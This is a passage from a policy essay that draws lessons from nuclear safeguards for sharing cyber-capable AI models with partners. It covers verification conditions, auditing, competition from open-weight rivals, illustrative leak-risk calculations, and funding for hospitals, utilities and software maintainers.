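A promise to use AI only for defence is as vague as the promise of peaceful use was. The supplier's logs show what a partner asked for but not why, and a security tester and a criminal may both want a working exploit for the same program. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a set of lessons from nuclear verification, Panda (2026) counts definitions and mechanics among the critical parts of the work. A useful condition on sharing cyber-capable AI would specify something the supplier can observe.

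For example, a supplier could account for software flaws much as inspectors account for plutonium. It can estimate from its logs roughly how many serious flaws a partner has found in other people's software. It could require the partner to report each one to the maintainers within a fixed time, and compare the number reported with the number found. A large gap would give the supplier a reason to question the partner, though it would not prove hoarding, because some findings are duplicates or false alarms. When Anthropic wanted to know how many flaws its partners had found, it relied on a survey that only some of them answered.

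AI suppliers can enforce conditions at once by ending access, but doing so may hurt the public. An electricity company that loses access for breaking a rule, for example, becomes easier to attack. The United States faced a similar problem at Tarapur, where stopping the fuel could have ended existing inspections. A programme with several levels of access, such as Anthropic's, lets the supplier impose a milder penalty by moving a partner down a level.

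No outside body routinely checks the companies that run these programmes, whereas the IAEA gradually took over nuclear inspections from the United States. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, consider what AI regulators could learn from the agency's double task of promoting and controlling nuclear technology. Hatz found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the idea. The IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules, software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and governments disagree about the risks of AI.

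These objections are weaker for auditing an access programme, because an auditor would need to read one company's existing logs and vetting files rather than search the world for hidden AI projects. One study in Hatz's review argues that governments could verify AI treaties about as well as nuclear ones if they concentrated on chips. Tracking chips might show who was training large models, but it would not show what a partner did with one.

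A company could test whether its conditions work by hiring security professionals to pose as partners and break the rules. If its monitors missed most of the violations, the company could not enforce the conditions and would have to depend on choosing trustworthy partners.

### Rival suppliers

In the reactor trade, competition weakened a supplier's conditions only when a rival asked for less, as West Germany did with Brazil.

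AI customers can switch suppliers more easily than reactor customers could, because they can download a rival's model for free. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear rules as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can supply. Even then, it argues, export controls mainly give the members time before competitors catch up. O'Keefe expected China to offer technological help with fewer conditions, and thought the American offer would have to be generous to compete.

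Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more hopeful that suppliers can keep control. He reports that each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. He therefore thinks governments could sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections, under a supplier agreement similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

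Belfield's figures give good reason to expect that chip controls can slow a rival. They give less reason to expect that the controls can protect conditions on access, because a rival has to train a comparable model and publish its weights only once. Other people can then run the model with far fewer chips than it took to train. Belfield also assumes that better models will continue to need much more computing power, and says his proposals would be less compelling if better algorithms made up the difference. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, have stayed within months of the closed American ones despite the chip controls.

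A supplier in this position must avoid conditions that drive honest partners to a Chinese model. It also has little time to coordinate with other suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took 18 years after India's test to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. An AI supplier with a lead of six months would need to agree on common conditions with its competitors before launching a model.

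This lesson would be weaker if most organisations that were refused access just waited, or if customers accepted strict conditions because the restricted models were so much better at security work. Companies could find out by asking rejected applicants what they used instead.

### Two illustrative calculations

The risk of leaks is a reason to admit few partners and vet them slowly, but the short lead is a reason to admit many quickly. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody outside the companies knows how often partners leak.

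If each partner has a 1 per cent chance of a leak while the supplier is ahead, independently of the others, the chance that none of 50 partners leaks is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 39 per cent. With 200 partners, it rises to about 87 per cent. Project Glasswing had roughly 50 partners before June and 200 after. To keep the overall risk at 39 per cent with 200 partners, the supplier would have to cut each partner's risk to about a quarter of one per cent.

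If rivals trail by six months, a partner admitted on the first day has six months to find and repair flaws before attackers can get a comparable model, while one admitted after five months has only one. Longer vetting may reduce the risk of a leak, but each month of it shortens the partner's head start by a sixth of the longest possible.

The two calculations can be combined under the worst-case assumption that any leak gives attackers the full ability and ends the head start for everyone. Suppose the supplier admits all its partners on the first day and each partner's 1 per cent risk is spread evenly over the six months. With N partners, leaks then occur at a rate of r = 0.01005 × N ÷ 6 a month, and the average head start is (1 − e^(−6r)) ÷ r months.

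| Partners admitted on the first day | Chance of at least one leak | Average head start | Total for all partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 4.7 months | 236 partner-months |
| 200 | 87% | 2.6 months | 517 partner-months |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.6 months | 597 partner-months |

Going from 50 partners to 200 slightly more than doubles the total head start. Going from 200 to 1,000 adds only about 15 per cent and leaves each partner an average of 18 days. Open-source maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so a partner with 18 days could not do much. On these assumptions, the total cannot exceed about 597 partner-months, however many partners the supplier admits.

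This worst case would be realistic if partners held the weights and one of them lost a copy. A stolen login is less serious because the thief can use it only until the supplier notices, and so is a leaked exploit, because it works against only one flaw. If most leaks are of these two kinds, a large programme would do much better than the table shows.

Leaks are also unlikely to be independent. Many partners reach the model through the same few cloud platforms, so one flaw in a platform could expose all of them. Suppose half of each partner's 1 per cent risk comes from a shared fault that would expose everyone, and half from the partner's own mistakes. The chance of at least one leak falls to about 23 per cent with 50 partners and 63 per cent with 200. But there is now a half per cent chance that everyone leaks at once, which the supplier can reduce only by making the shared platform more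 secure, not by admitting fewer partners.

Differences between partners may matter more than shared faults. Suppose 180 of the 200 partners are careful, with a 0.2 per cent chance of a leak each, and the other 20 have an 8 per cent chance each. The average is still about 1 per cent, and the chance of at least one leak is still about 87 per cent. If the supplier leaves out the 20 weak partners, the chance falls to 30 per cent. A strict security requirement would reduce the risk much more than cutting 20 partners at random. But the weakest partners may be hospitals and water companies, which have few security staff and badly need the help.

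### Paying for the capacity to use the help

Countries that received American research reactors had to cover the running costs and supply the scientists and projects themselves. South Korea could do this, and it got far more from the help than Colombia or Thailand did.

Krishnan expects the same problem with AI at most water utilities and hospital networks. Anthropic promised $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing, and Krishnan wanted some of the credits reserved for these organisations and distributed by federal agencies. Credits do not pay for staff, so the engineers Anthropic began sending to infrastructure operators in October should help more.

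Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that governments also promise to buy security tools that meet a set standard. Hospitals and utilities are a small and scattered market, so security firms have little reason to build products for them without a guaranteed buyer. They also mention a proposal by Kamile Lukosiute, of the research group GovAI, for a national programme to train people to install AI tools and steer the trainees towards defenders who can't afford to hire engineers.

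Some systems are hard to repair even when their owners have plenty of money. Krishnan's examples are a pacemaker already implanted in a patient and a nuclear plant that its operators cannot shut down for every update. The owners of such systems need backups and staff who can take over by hand. If a programme's managers measured success by the number of patches, they would overlook this work.

AI suppliers have an advantage over reactor suppliers because a repair to shared software protects everyone who installs it, whereas a research reactor in Colombia did little for a hospital in Peru. Paying the people who maintain widely used programs may therefore protect a hospital better than giving the hospital a model. The maintainers need help checking reports and testing patches, and most of that work does not require access to the restricted model. Suppliers can protect many more organisations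 this way without admitting more partners who might leak it.

This lesson would be wrong if organisations that received money and engineers repaired their systems no faster than similar ones that received only a model. Researchers never had a clean test of the nuclear version because of the selection effect, but AI companies could run one for AI. When more hospitals qualify for help than a company can serve at once, it could draw lots to decide who goes first and compare how quickly the early and late groups repair their systems. The results might come too late for the model being shared, but they would help the company decide how to share the next one.
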